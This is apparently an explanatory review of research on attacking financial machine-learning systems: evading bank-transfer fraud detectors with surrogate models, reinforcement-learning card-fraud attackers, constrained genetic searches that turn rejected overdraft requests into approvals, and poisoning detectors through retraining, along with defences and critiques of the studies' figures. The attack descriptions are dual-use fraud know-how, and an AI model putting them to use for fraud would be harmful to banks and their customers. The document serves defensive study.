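Partial knowledge of the bank's system made little difference. Under the small-transfer plan, the random forest missed 63% of the black-box attacker's transfers, compared with 57% when the attacker had the bank's training data and 65% when he knew its features. Carminati and colleagues conclude that either kind of knowledge alone gives no significant advantage. But the black-box attacker's surrogate had a lot in common with its target, because both datasets came from the same bank and their synthetic frauds came from the same experts' recipes. The researchers did not test a surrogate trained on another bank's data, which might do much worse.

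The white-box attacker's evasion rate was necessarily 100% against every detector, because his surrogate was the detector itself and he sent only transfers that he knew would pass. The share of planned transfers that he could send is more informative. Under the small-transfer plan, this share was 39.3% against the random forest and 99.5% against logistic regression.

In tests by Carminati and colleagues, the black-box attacker sometimes stole more than the white-box attacker, even though they treat the white-box loss as an upper bound on what a bank can lose. Under the large-transfer plan, the black-box attacker took 8.1 million euros past the random forest and the white-box attacker 7.7 million. Against BankSealer, the figures were 11.7 million and 5.3 million. The white-box attacker never risked an alert, while the black-box attacker sent more transfers and accepted that the bank would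 catch some. To estimate its worst-case loss, a bank should also test a white-box attacker who accepts that some transfers will be caught.

### Transfers that pass and victims whose attacker is caught

Under the small-transfer plan, the random forest missed 63% of the black-box attacker's transfers but still detected 93% of the attacks, because one flagged transfer is enough to expose the attack on a victim. The attacker sent about 12 transfers per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass only 0.4% of the time. Under the large-transfer plan, he sent about 3.5 per victim, and the share of attacks detected fell to 68%, although the share of transfers missed hardly changed.

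The detection rate matters more to a bank that freezes accounts within minutes, and the evasion rate matters more to one that investigates the next day. If each transfer has the same 63% chance of evading detection and the bank freezes the account at the first alert, the thief gets an average of 1.7 transfers out, worth about 4,300 euros. If the bank reacts only after all 12 transfers, he keeps about 7.6 of them, worth 18,900 euros. Large transfers are a risk even for a bank that freezes the account immediately. At 15,000 euros each, the same reasoning gives a loss of about 20,000 euros per victim.

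Carminati and colleagues argue that the high detection rate makes the attack unattractive, because a detected thief risks prosecution. This seems too optimistic. The attacker they describe can use a VPN to disguise where he connects from, and the money goes to a money mule, someone who receives stolen funds on his behalf. An alert can therefore stop the theft without identifying him.

### Errors and gaps in the figures

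The abstract's 60% minimum holds for the random forest in the black-box tests, but six entries in the full results are lower. The lowest is 45%, for the active-learning detector against an attacker who has the bank's training data. The list that pairs surrogates with detectors swaps the names of XGBoost and logistic regression. The table above follows the model descriptions and the results, which agree with each other.

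The researchers write that the three plans steal the same total amount, but the planned totals are 4, 16 and 24 million euros, so the raw losses are hard to compare. The black-box attacker got 16%, 17% and 34% of the planned totals past the random forest, so the large-transfer plan still did best. The formula for the attack detection rate also contains an error, because it gives the average number of flagged transfers per victim rather than a share of victims. The published percentages evidently follow the definition given in words.

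The money figures are the most puzzling because the reported loss is much smaller than the evasion rate implies. Under the small-transfer plan, the black-box attacker sent 936 transfers. At 2,500 euros each and a 63% evasion rate, the loss would be about 1.47 million euros, but the reported loss with the random forest is 650,507 euros. That equals about 260 transfers, or 28% of those sent.

Averaging explains part of the gap, because the evasion rate gives each victim equal weight, however many transfers the attacker sends. If both of one victim's two transfers pass and none of another's 18 do, the average is 50%, but only 10% of the money gets out. Averaging cannot explain the whole gap. If 260 of 936 transfers pass and the bank detects 93% of the attacks, the average cannot exceed about 53%, however the transfers are divided among the 80 victims. The researchers may have stopped counting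 a victim's losses once the detector caught the attack, but their formula has no such rule. Multiplying these average rates would not give a bank a reliable estimate of its own losses.

### Attackers that learn from declines

The newest transfers in the Milan study are from February 2015, so its percentages are not estimates for today's systems. Researchers still cite the study, including in the benchmark *FraudBench* (2026). Recent studies of payment fraud have modelled a different attacker but have not repeated the test on new bank transfers.

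In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that the attacker has a month of the victim's history, because getting it would require infecting the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card. In a thesis that used industrial data, Lunghi also found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal. The objection is strong for card fraud but weaker for the Milan setting, where a thief who has logged in to an online account can read the past transfers.

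The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* needs neither the history nor a surrogate. He uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program draws values for the features it controls, such as the amount, from a probability distribution. It sends the payment and receives a reward of 1 if the bank accepts it and 0 if the bank blocks it. It then adjusts the distribution to make successful values more likely. Because the attacker experiments with real payments rather than on a surrogate, he can lose a card each time the bank blocks a payment.

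Lunghi and colleagues tested the program on simulated card payments. Each detector combined a machine-learning model with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table gives the average share of payments accepted since the start of the attack.

| Detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
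| Random forest | No aggregates, all hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | No aggregates, all hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The rows with hidden aggregates are more realistic, because a card thief seldom knows the card's past averages. In that setting, the program learned almost nothing useful against the random forest, which was already missing 18% of ordinary frauds. The neural network missed about as many ordinary frauds but failed almost completely under attack. If the attacker loses one card each time a payment is blocked, the first 300 payments would lose them about 228 cards against the random forest and 60 against the neural network. The random forest also resisted attack better than the neural network in Milan. A bank that compares models only on ordinary fraud would miss this difference.

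Lunghi and colleagues do not claim that their program is ready for use in real attacks. They give it an immediate answer to every payment and unlimited attempts, and it does not handle categories such as type of merchant. They also report success rates of 64% to 96% after 4,000 attempts on real card payments, but these payments come from the public dataset that Fok and colleagues used, so the attacker again sets inputs that no cardholder can choose.

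Some evidence suggests that real fraudsters adapt when their payments are declined. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied payments from March 2025 to January 2026 at Ant International, a payment company. In one real case, a fraudster adapted crudely, rapidly retrying the same amount on several cards and then continuing with a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

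He and colleagues trained a simulated fraudster on real fraud histories and used its payments to retrain the company's detectors. In a 30-day live comparison, two detectors that screened the riskiest 2% of payments caught about 44% and 45% of fraud, up from 41% and 42%. The company stopped 393 more fraudulent payments, worth $9,738. The gain was real but modest, and the comparison did not measure how the retrained detectors would perform against a new learning attacker. The low catch rates are also a reason to doubt the Milan baseline, where the random forest caught 96% of ordinary frauds. The two settings differ in many ways, but the synthetic frauds were probably easier to catch than real ones.

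Amazon has tried a similar approach on fraudulent business registrations. *ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) rewards a language model for inventing registrations that get low risk scores, then retrains the detector on the results. The simulated attacker sees the scores, which a criminal normally does not. Such work is still uncommon. A January 2026 survey chapter by Lunghi and two co-authors concludes that researchers have largely ignored attacks on card-fraud detection. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud benchmark for AI agents that spend money, uses fixed attacks and leaves adaptive ones to future work.

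A bank can also change its detector so that fraudsters have more trouble learning to evade it. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) reports that small, regular changes made it much harder for a simulated fraudster to learn a good strategy. *RESONANT* (2024) proposes switching among several models. *Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) extends this idea with simulations on 80 million real transactions. Switching often lowered the detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank fraud above legitimate payments, by less than 2%, and the benefit outweighed this loss under harsher attacks.

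Switching between models should work best against an attacker who learns from the bank's replies. It offers less protection against the Milan attacker, who does not learn from them. With a single surrogate model, he got most of his transfers past the random forest, the neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression, so a bank that switched among those four would still have missed most of them. Carminati and colleagues also warn that transfers that evade detection could distort the bank's next round of training, which the Milan group later tested as a poisoning attack.

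## An overdraft model tested with valid applications only

The Milan researchers kept their attacks realistic by starting from raw transfers, where the attacker chose only an amount and a time. Realism is harder to achieve with a credit model, because an applicant can influence many fields at once. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a bank's credit model and counted an attack as successful only if the application was valid. None of the standard attacks succeeded. A search designed around the bank's rules turned about one in twelve rejected requests into approvals.

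### The model and its data

The bank was BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. When a customer makes a payment that exceeds the account balance, the bank's payment software uses the model to decide whether to allow the overdraft. If the model recommends rejection, an employee reviews the request and can overrule the model. If the model approves, the payment goes through, so an attacker who gets an approval avoids human review.

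The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees, each up to eight levels deep. It uses 46 features, which the bank gathers from about a dozen sources. The researchers treated 16 of them as features that a customer could change. The other 30 include values that the bank controls, such as a customer's risk level, and totals built up from past behaviour. A confidentiality agreement kept the real features secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether a customer could change all 16.

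The bank had 400,000 past requests from a 30-month period and used 275,000 to train the forest and 125,000 to test it. Each request had a label showing whether the customer repaid on time or, if the bank had rejected the request, whether later transactions suggested that the customer would have done so. The forest correctly classified 99% of the training requests and 80% of the test requests.

### Attacks that ignored the bank's rules

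The researchers first ran three published attacks on test requests that the model had classified correctly. One attack, which works on decision trees, alters a request until enough of the trees' outputs change, and it flipped 75% of the decisions. The other two follow a gradient, which a forest of decision trees lacks, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked this surrogate. Those attacks had success rates of 17% and 80%. None of the three attacks produced a valid request.

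Ghamizi and colleagues then tried to make the tree attack follow the rules by leaving immutable features alone, keeping each value within its limits and updating any field that depended on a changed one. They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. It produced a valid request in 0.2% of cases and changed the decision in 26%, but never did both for the same request. Changing a decision usually requires changing several features, and each change can break a rule that the original request satisfied.

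### Turning a rule into a number

Some of the bank's rules set a range. For example, the payment must exceed the balance, because otherwise the request isn't for an overdraft. Other rules allow only certain values, such as a whole number from 1 to 10 for a customer's risk level. Others connect several fields, such as the rule that a customer's debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

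The instalment on a loan shows how a search can use such a rule. A loan of 10,000 euros at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14 euros. If the search lowers the loan to 9,500 euros and keeps the rate and term, it must also lower the instalment to 315.54 euros. A record that still shows 332.14 is wrong by 16.60 euros, and one that shows 320 is wrong by 4.46. A simple validity check rejects both, but a search that measures the error can keep the second record, which is closer to being valid, and improve it.

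CoEvA2, short for Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, turns every rule into a penalty that is zero if the request satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The program puts the penalties on a common scale and averages them.

### How CoEvA2 searches

CoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes. It gives each altered request a total, and lower totals are better:

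total = 2 × *f*₁ + 1 × *f*₂ + 100 × *f*₃ + 1,000 × *f*₄

Here *f*₁ is the model's estimated probability that the request belongs to the rejected class, *f*₂ is the distance from the original request, *f*₃ is one divided by the overdraft amount, and *f*₄ is the average penalty. The researchers chose the weights with the bank. Validity matters most, followed by the overdraft amount. Distance mainly serves to rank requests that already succeed.

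Suppose two altered requests ask for the same amount and are each at a distance of 0.5 from the original, and the model approves any request with a probability below 0.40. Request A has a probability of 0.30 and an average penalty of 0.01. Request B has a probability of 0.45 and no penalty. Leaving out the amount, which is the same for both, A's total is 0.6 + 0.5 + 10 = 11.1 and B's is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The search ranks B above A because B is a request that a customer could make, even though the model still rejects it.

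The search for each rejected request runs as follows:

1. The program makes 40 versions of the request, with random values for the mutable features. These values respect the limits on single features but may break rules that connect several.
2. It compares the versions in pairs and keeps the better one from each pair.
3. It combines pairs of the 20 survivors to create 20 new versions.
4. It gives each mutable feature of a new version a 1-in-16 chance of a random change, so a new version gets one such change on average.
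5. It repeats the last three steps for 10,000 generations and returns the valid requests from the final one.

The program allows invalid requests during its search because later changes can make them valid. For example, one generation might lower the loan amount, leaving the request invalid until a later generation adjusts the instalment to match.

### What the 13,000 examples amount to

Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 requests drawn at random from the 19,274 test requests the model had correctly rejected. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered request was valid, it was for more than 1,000 currency units and the model approved it. The table compares the full search with versions that lack one or more of its objectives.

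| Search | Valid | Decision changed | Both | Both, and over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| All four objectives | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

Staying close to the original request helps the search because that request satisfies every rule and valid requests are common near it. Without the amount objective, the search found valid requests that changed more decisions, but only for small sums. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the model.

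A rate of 8.45% is about 338 of the 4,000 requests. The researchers also report more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but 338 final populations of 40 examples each would contain 13,520, so most of the 13,000 are probably variants of the same few hundred attacks. That makes 8.45% the more useful figure. It applies only to requests that the model had rightly rejected.

The bank checked many of the examples, which is good evidence that they were valid, but it is less clear that a customer could find them. CoEvA2 needs no access to the trees, but it needs the model's probability for each candidate. Each generation has 20 new candidates, so 10,000 generations take about 200,000 queries. The successful searches met the constraints and reached the maximum amount within 200 generations, but even that takes about 4,000 queries. That is far more than a customer could make unnoticed, so the attack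 is more plausible for someone with a copy of the model or a good surrogate.

CoEvA2's failures do not prove that the other 91.55% of requests were safe, because a different search might have succeeded. An exact solver could in principle determine whether they were safe, but the one the researchers tried on a smaller credit dataset found no valid example in 20 hours. CoEvA2 was also slow, taking about 24 days on the bank's server to run the 4,000 searches, or roughly nine minutes each.

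### Retraining against one attack

The researchers then retrained the forest on 4,000 of the valid adversarial examples, labelled as rejections. They ran CoEvA2 again on 4,000 rejected requests not used in the retraining, and it found no valid adversarial examples. The true success rate of this attack, run this way, is therefore probably below 0.1%.

The result is much weaker evidence about other attacks, partly because the training examples had so much in common. In the successful searches, CoEvA2 raised the overdraft to the maximum the system authorises and kept it there. The retrained forest could have blocked the attack just by becoming stricter about maximum-sized requests from customers like these. CoEvA2 would then fail, since its weights keep driving it towards the maximum, but an attacker who asked for half as much might still succeed. The researchers did not test this, though they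 could easily have done so by running the same search with a lower weight on the amount.

Ghamizi and colleagues also suggest that the bank run the original and retrained models side by side and suspect an attack when the original approves a request that the retrained one rejects. Whether this works depends on how often the models disagree about honest requests, and the researchers do not report the retrained model's accuracy on these. If the models disagreed in this way on 1% of honest requests, and one request in 10,000 were an attack, the bank would investigate about 100 honest requests for each attack.

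Later work from the same university shows that testing with only one attack can be misleading. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) developed a successor, MoEvA2, in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. It starts from copies of the original application instead of random versions, and it replaces the weighted total with a preference for candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective. The researchers used public loan records from Lending Club, an American online lender, to compare MoEvA2 with C-PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradient and penalizes broken rules. Against a neural network, MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the rejected applications and C-PGD for 9.85%.

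Simonetto's 2024 thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, gives the success rates of both attacks after the researchers retrained the network on examples from one of them.

| Training examples added | C-PGD succeeds | MoEvA2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| From C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| From MoEvA2 | 2.70% | 85.20% |

A lender that retrained on MoEvA2's examples and then tested only with C-PGD would see the attack succeed 2.70% of the time and might think its model was secure. MoEvA2 could still alter most rejected applications so that the model accepted them. Retraining did slow MoEvA2, which took 12 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the original network and 100 generations against the retrained one.

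Random forests responded much better to retraining. On Lending Club data, it cut MoEvA2's success rate against a forest from 41.51% to 3.90%, which fits the result at the Luxembourg bank. But the test again used the same attack that had generated the training examples.

Simonetto also tested a defence that adds artificial rules. The lender computes a new feature from two existing ones, and the attacker's record has to contain the matching value. This cut MoEvA2's success rate against the forest to 19.73%, or to 0.77% when combined with retraining. The benefit may be much smaller against real applicants, because the lender's own software computes the new feature, so their records satisfy the rule automatically. An attack that recalculated the feature after each change would have the same advantage. Simonetto concedes that an adaptive attack could defeat the defence.

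Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a broader comparison of attacks on Lending Club data. They tested logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, changing only fields that an applicant controls. Training on one gradient attack also helped against other gradient attacks, but gave little protection against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results without harming performance on ordinary applications. A lender that retrains its model should probably use a mixture of attacks and reserve at least one different kind for testing.

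### One attack under different rules

A test's rules can affect its result as much as the choice of attack. *FraudBench*, an August 2026 preprint from the University of Sydney, measures this by running the same attack on the same models under different rules. The attack, an improved version of C-PGD, can change each numerical input by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of 8,000 euros, the attack could raise or lower a loan amount by up to 800 euros.

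With no constraints, the attack can change any input, and every changed prediction counts as a success. The researchers also filtered this attack's results to count only valid records. In another version, they built the constraints into the attack. After each step on Lending Club data, the program recalculates the instalment from the loan amount, rate and term. If the attack lowers the 10,000-euro loan to 9,500 euros, the program sets the instalment to 315.54 euros before continuing. The strictest version also freezes everything the attacker could not control, such as credit-bureau records.

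The table gives the average number of changed predictions that were valid, and their share of all changed predictions. IEEE-CIS is a public dataset of online payments.

| Rules | Lending Club | Share valid | IEEE-CIS | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Filter afterwards | 3.7 | 100% | 0 | – |
| Constraints in the attack | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| Constraints and attacker limits | 2,832.3 | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |

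Filtering out invalid records leaves almost no results on Lending Club, because the attack changes the loan amount, rate and instalment separately and the new values rarely fit the formula that links them. The attack found thousands of valid records once the program corrected the instalment at every step, so a lender that relied on filtering would wrongly conclude that its model was nearly immune.

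Limiting the attacker on Lending Club raised the number of valid records that changed the prediction from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. Dividing each count by its share of valid records gives the total number of changed predictions, which is about 2,830 in both cases. The valid count rose because the limits stopped the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. The program did not repair the fields in those rules, but the limits froze many of them. The fields that a borrower does control, such as income and loan amount, were enough to change just as many predictions.

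On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 changed predictions without the attacker limits and about four with them. The limits removed nearly all the attacker's power because the model relied mainly on features that a payer cannot change. A firm could use this comparison to choose features that keep the model accurate but are harder for customers to alter.

The IEEE-CIS attacker may be too weak, though. The dataset represents a category such as card type as a set of numbers, with 1 for the true type and 0 for the rest. The attack can lower Visa from 1 to 0.9 and raise Mastercard from 0 to 0.1, but the program then restores whichever type has the largest number, which is always the original one. The simulated fraudster can therefore never change a category, while a real one with several stolen cards could easily switch card types.

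### Which model looks safest

*FraudBench* also compares a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the two with logistic regression. It uses a black-box attack based on random search because XGBoost has no gradient for an attack to follow. The researchers rank the models by PR-AUC, a precision-recall score that measures how well a model places bad cases above good ones. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of bad cases in the data.

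On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored highest without rules (0.109) and XGBoost scored lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost scored highest (0.548) and the neural network lowest (0.432). On Lending Club data, filtering moved the ensemble from second place to first, ahead of XGBoost.

These reversals occur because filtering brings the scores close to those without any attack. The neural network scored 0.433 on IEEE-CIS and 0.308 on Lending Club without an attack, and 0.432 and 0.305 after filtering. The program evidently restores the original record whenever the altered one is invalid, so the filtered ranking mostly shows which model is best on ordinary data. The unfiltered ranking counts attacks that nobody could carry out. The researchers did not run the black-box attack with constraints built in, so a bank cannot use either ranking to judge which model would best resist a real fraudster.

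### Defences under the strictest rules

The researchers tested defences for the neural network under the strictest rules. The table gives precision-recall scores, including those for Sparkov, a dataset of simulated card payments. Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit.

| Dataset | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack after adversarial training | Attack with clipping |
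|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets but not on a fourth, a set of card payments with disguised features and no usable constraints, where the score under attack was 0.598 without the defence and 0.580 with it. Clipping did not help on Lending Club and was harmful elsewhere. It is unlikely to stop an attack that moves each input by only a tenth of a standard deviation, because most altered values stay well inside the limits. It may also remove unusually large payments, which are often the best sign of fraud.

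On Lending Club, the retrained network scored slightly higher under attack than the original network did without one. Retraining may have made the network robust, but the researchers generated the training examples with the same attack they used in the test, and a gradient attack can also fail because it gets stuck. The results for C-PGD and MoEvA2 show how much the results of two attacks can differ, and *FraudBench* leaves a comparison with MoEvA2 to future work.

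The ensemble scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS in the same comparison. The preprint does not explain how the researchers ran a gradient attack on an ensemble that contains XGBoost, so this figure is hard to interpret.

All these results come from three runs with different random seeds, which is few for datasets where fraud is rare. The Lending Club network was also weak. It scored 0.308, while random guessing would score about 0.20 because one loan in five in the data is a bad case. A model that separates good and bad borrowers so poorly may have many of them near its threshold, where a small change can alter the prediction. The count of 2,832.3 is good evidence that filtering can hide attacks, but a poor estimate of how many would succeed against a stronger lending model. The preprint also does not state how many records the researchers attacked, so readers cannot convert the counts into success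 rates.

The attack also doesn't account for the attacker's monetary costs. Changing income by a tenth of a standard deviation counts the same as changing the loan amount by a tenth of its standard deviation, although a false income may require a forged payslip and requesting a smaller loan costs nothing. CoEvA2 does reward larger overdrafts, but it too leaves out these costs.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, reports that small changes to credit records raised expected portfolio loss by about 5%. This figure is a poor measure of the attacker's profit. Expected loss is each borrower's probability of default times the exposure times the share lost in a default, added up across borrowers. If the probabilities come from the attacked model, a fraudster who makes himself look safer lowers the expected loss while raising the lender's actual loss.

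### Neural networks at the same bank

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including Lending Club, using an attack that combines a fast gradient method with MoEvA2's slower search. Without a defence, five types of network were 66% to 70% accurate on ordinary Lending Club records. Under attack, accuracy fell below 8% for four of them and to 53.6% for the fifth. Adversarial training raised one type's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% but lowered the fifth's to 12.1%, because that network no longer worked properly even on ordinary records. The benchmark does not include attacks on tree ensembles, so it is of limited use to a bank that relies on them.

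Simonetto repeated this kind of test on 1,093,587 records from BGL BNP Paribas, again with neural networks. The attack started from records in the rejected class. For one type of network, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 43.3% to 75.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. For another, it lowered accuracy under attack from 8.1% to 1.2%. After the training, a third type misclassified nearly all rejected records, whether or not they had been attacked. Because the same defence can help one model and harm another, even at the same bank, the bank has to test each retrained model before using it. The test results may not hold for long, since the bank estimated that without supervision, changes in its data would force it to rebuild its system every year.

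## Poisoning a fraud detector through its own retraining

When a fraudulent payment passes the detector, the bank may later retrain the detector on it as an example of a legitimate payment. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), from the same Milan group that had tested evasion on bank transfers, presents an attack that exploits this. The attacker steals through transfers that the detector passes, waits for the bank to retrain on them, and then raises the amounts. He cannot edit the bank's records or choose their labels. In simulations with 30 victims over two months, an attacker with a copy of the detector stole up to about a million euros.

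### Three rounds of an invented attack

Suppose a bank's simple fraud detector checks only transfers to recently added recipients and stops any above a limit. At each retraining, the bank sets this limit halfway between the largest such transfer labelled legitimate and the smallest labelled fraud. Initially, these are 400 and 2,000 euros, so the limit is 1,200 euros. A thief who has taken over a customer's account sends one transfer before each retraining.

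| Round | Limit | Thief sends | Label the bank stores | Limit after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,150 | Legitimate | 1,575 |
| 2 | 1,575 | 1,500 | Legitimate | 1,750 |
| 3 | 1,750 | 1,700 | Legitimate | 1,850 |

The thief takes 4,350 euros. If the limit had stayed at 1,200, three transfers of 1,150 would have brought him 3,450, so the poisoning added 900. A real detector is trained on hundreds of thousands of records, so a single transfer would change it much less.

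The Milan attacker follows the same cycle with better tools. He picks an amount and time that fit the victim's habits and, as in the evasion study, checks the transfer on a surrogate model. If the surrogate classifies it as fraud, he lowers the amount and tries again, giving up once the theft is no longer worthwhile. Without a copy of the detector, he had to discard about nine in ten candidate transfers. If the bank flags any transfer he makes, it freezes the account and he loses that victim.

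After each retraining, the attacker sends more and larger transfers. The most cautious of his three plans raises the amount by 75% a round and the greediest by 175%, with limits on the size of each increase. Starting from 300 euros, three such increases would take the cautious attacker to about 1,600 euros and the greedy one to about 6,200, if the detector kept passing his transfers.

### Retraining schedules and late complaints

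Suppose the thief in the invented example strikes on days 1, 15 and 29, and the bank retrains on days 14, 28 and 42. If the customer complains on day 10, the bank relabels the first transfer as fraud before any model learns from it. If the customer complains on day 30, two versions of the detector have already learned from the thief's transfers. The day-42 version trains on all three with the correct label. The smallest known fraud is now 1,150 euros and the limit falls to 775 euros, well below its starting value. More frequent retraining therefore speeds up both the poisoning and the repair.

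The bank could also wait before treating undisputed payments as legitimate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that it takes days or weeks to learn whether a card payment was fraudulent, and that payment companies commonly evaluate fraud models over 120 days or more. If nearly all victims complain within 30 days, a 30-day wait would keep most of the poison out of training, but the detector would learn about honest changes in customers' behaviour a month late. Waiting would not help against a fraud ring that pays its own shop from its own accounts, because nobody would complain.

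Paladini and colleagues leave customers' complaints out of their simulation, so only an alert from the detector protects a victim. This probably overstates the losses for a bank whose customers check their accounts. They found little difference between retraining weekly and every two weeks, except when a white-box attacker targeted a neural network. That attacker stole 729,000 to 914,000 euros when the bank retrained weekly, compared with 461,000 to 555,000 when it retrained every two weeks.

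Some newer systems shorten the wait before poisoned data takes effect. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that automatically retrains its model when a seven-day performance measure is trending downward and has dropped by 5%. A tabular foundation model, a general-purpose model for data in rows and columns, needs no retraining because it takes labelled example rows as input with each new case. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests attacks that corrupt those rows and so take effect as soon as the model reads them.

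### What the attacker stole

The researchers attacked six detectors trained on an Italian bank's transfers, in which most of the frauds were synthetic. Five were standard models, including a support vector machine, which here draws a straight boundary between fraudulent and legitimate payments. The sixth was an active-learning detector similar to the one in the evasion study. The researchers ran each attack three times, with 30 random victims each time, and averaged the results.

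No detector caught the white-box attacker, who stole between 213,000 and 1,029,000 euros. The highest total, against the support vector machine, averages about 34,000 euros per victim. As the researchers describe it, the bank's data does not include account balances, so some of the simulated thefts may exceed what the customers had.

Attackers with less knowledge stole between 41,995 and 388,342 euros on average, depending on the detector and the plan. Paladini and colleagues write that the detectors eventually raised an alert for 55% to 91% of victims, although the lowest entry in their results is 53%. The median delay before an alert was between about three and 16 days, and the attacker kept what he had already taken.

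Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, reports a stronger attack. A cautious white-box attacker stole between about 975,000 and more than 2.5 million euros from 15 victims when the money went to Italian accounts, but only about 70,000 to 175,000 euros when it went abroad. These detectors score foreign transfers as more suspicious, so a bank's losses may depend heavily on whether the attacker can find an accomplice in the same country.

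### How much of the theft came from poisoning

These losses combine the effects of evasion and poisoning, which the Milan experiments do not separate. The published poisoning rates imply that an attacker without a copy of the detector got only about 55 to 114 transfers into a dataset of roughly 476,000, or at most 0.024% of the records. The attacker's share of the training data is tiny even though the bank gives recent records more weight, counting a six-month-old transfer only 37% as much as a new one.

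Each undetected transfer also helps the attacker before any retraining. The detector's features include the time since the customer last paid the same recipient and the total paid to that recipient over 30 days. After one successful theft, the accomplice's account is no longer new to the customer, so the unchanged model scores the next transfer as more normal. The small difference between weekly and two-weekly retraining is another reason to suspect that much of the money came from this effect and from plain evasion.

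The best evidence on the other side comes from the neural network, where weekly retraining nearly doubled some of the white-box losses. But the attacker raises the amounts he transfers after each retraining, so weekly retraining also gave him more chances to raise them. A run in which the bank left the stolen transfers out of its training data would have settled the question, but Paladini and colleagues don't report one.

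### Why outlier filters miss the poison

A defence that removes unusual records before training can miss poisoned records and then accept larger thefts. Suppose a customer has made 20 transfers with an average of 300 euros and a standard deviation of 100, and the filter removes any transfer more than three standard deviations above the average. The limit is then 600 euros, so a thief can send five transfers of 550 euros without having them removed. Those five raise the average to 350 euros and the standard deviation to about 134, which raises the limit to about 750 euros.

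Paladini and colleagues tested two outlier filters and found no consistent benefit. With the filters, average losses ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher, a variation the researchers attribute to the random choice of victims. This variation also indicates how noisy their other results are, since a filter that does nothing can appear to cut losses by almost a third.

Monitoring the whole stream of payments has a similar weakness. In tests on the IEEE-CIS payment data, Solozobov found that monitors always noticed when the inputs changed, but missed changes to which payments were fraudulent when the inputs looked the same. A careful poisoner tries to create the second kind of change.

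### Training on imitation frauds

The researchers' own defence is a form of adversarial training and starts from a weakness of the attacker. He can copy a customer's usual amounts and times, but the money has to go to an accomplice's account, and he normally connects from his own device. The bank therefore does the following at each retraining:

1. It trains the detector as usual.
2. It picks random legitimate transfers and keeps their amounts and times, but changes details such as the recipient's account, its country and the internet address. In one example, a 3,100-euro transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same size to a Spanish account.
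3. It runs these imitation frauds through the detector and keeps only the ones that pass.
4. It puts them into the training data in place of the originals, labelled as fraud, and trains the detector again.

The table gives the average amount stolen before and after the bank adopted this defence, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €52,800 → €49,500 (−6%) | €57,100 → €25,400 (−56%) | €273,500 → €206,800 (−24%) |
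| Logistic regression | €256,500 → €63,000 (−75%) | €316,000 → €87,200 (−72%) | €672,900 → €294,700 (−56%) |
| Neural network | €266,800 → €113,900 (−57%) | €276,300 → €97,200 (−65%) | €501,600 → €326,500 (−35%) |
| Random forest | €54,700 → €3,800 (−93%) | €81,400 → €14,000 (−83%) | €294,400 → €89,200 (−70%) |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 → €25,000 (−91%) | €250,900 → €36,000 (−86%) | €920,200 → €246,800 (−73%) |
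| XGBoost | €186,700 → €1,300 (−99%) | €158,300 → €0 (−100%) | €424,300 → €102,400 (−76%) |

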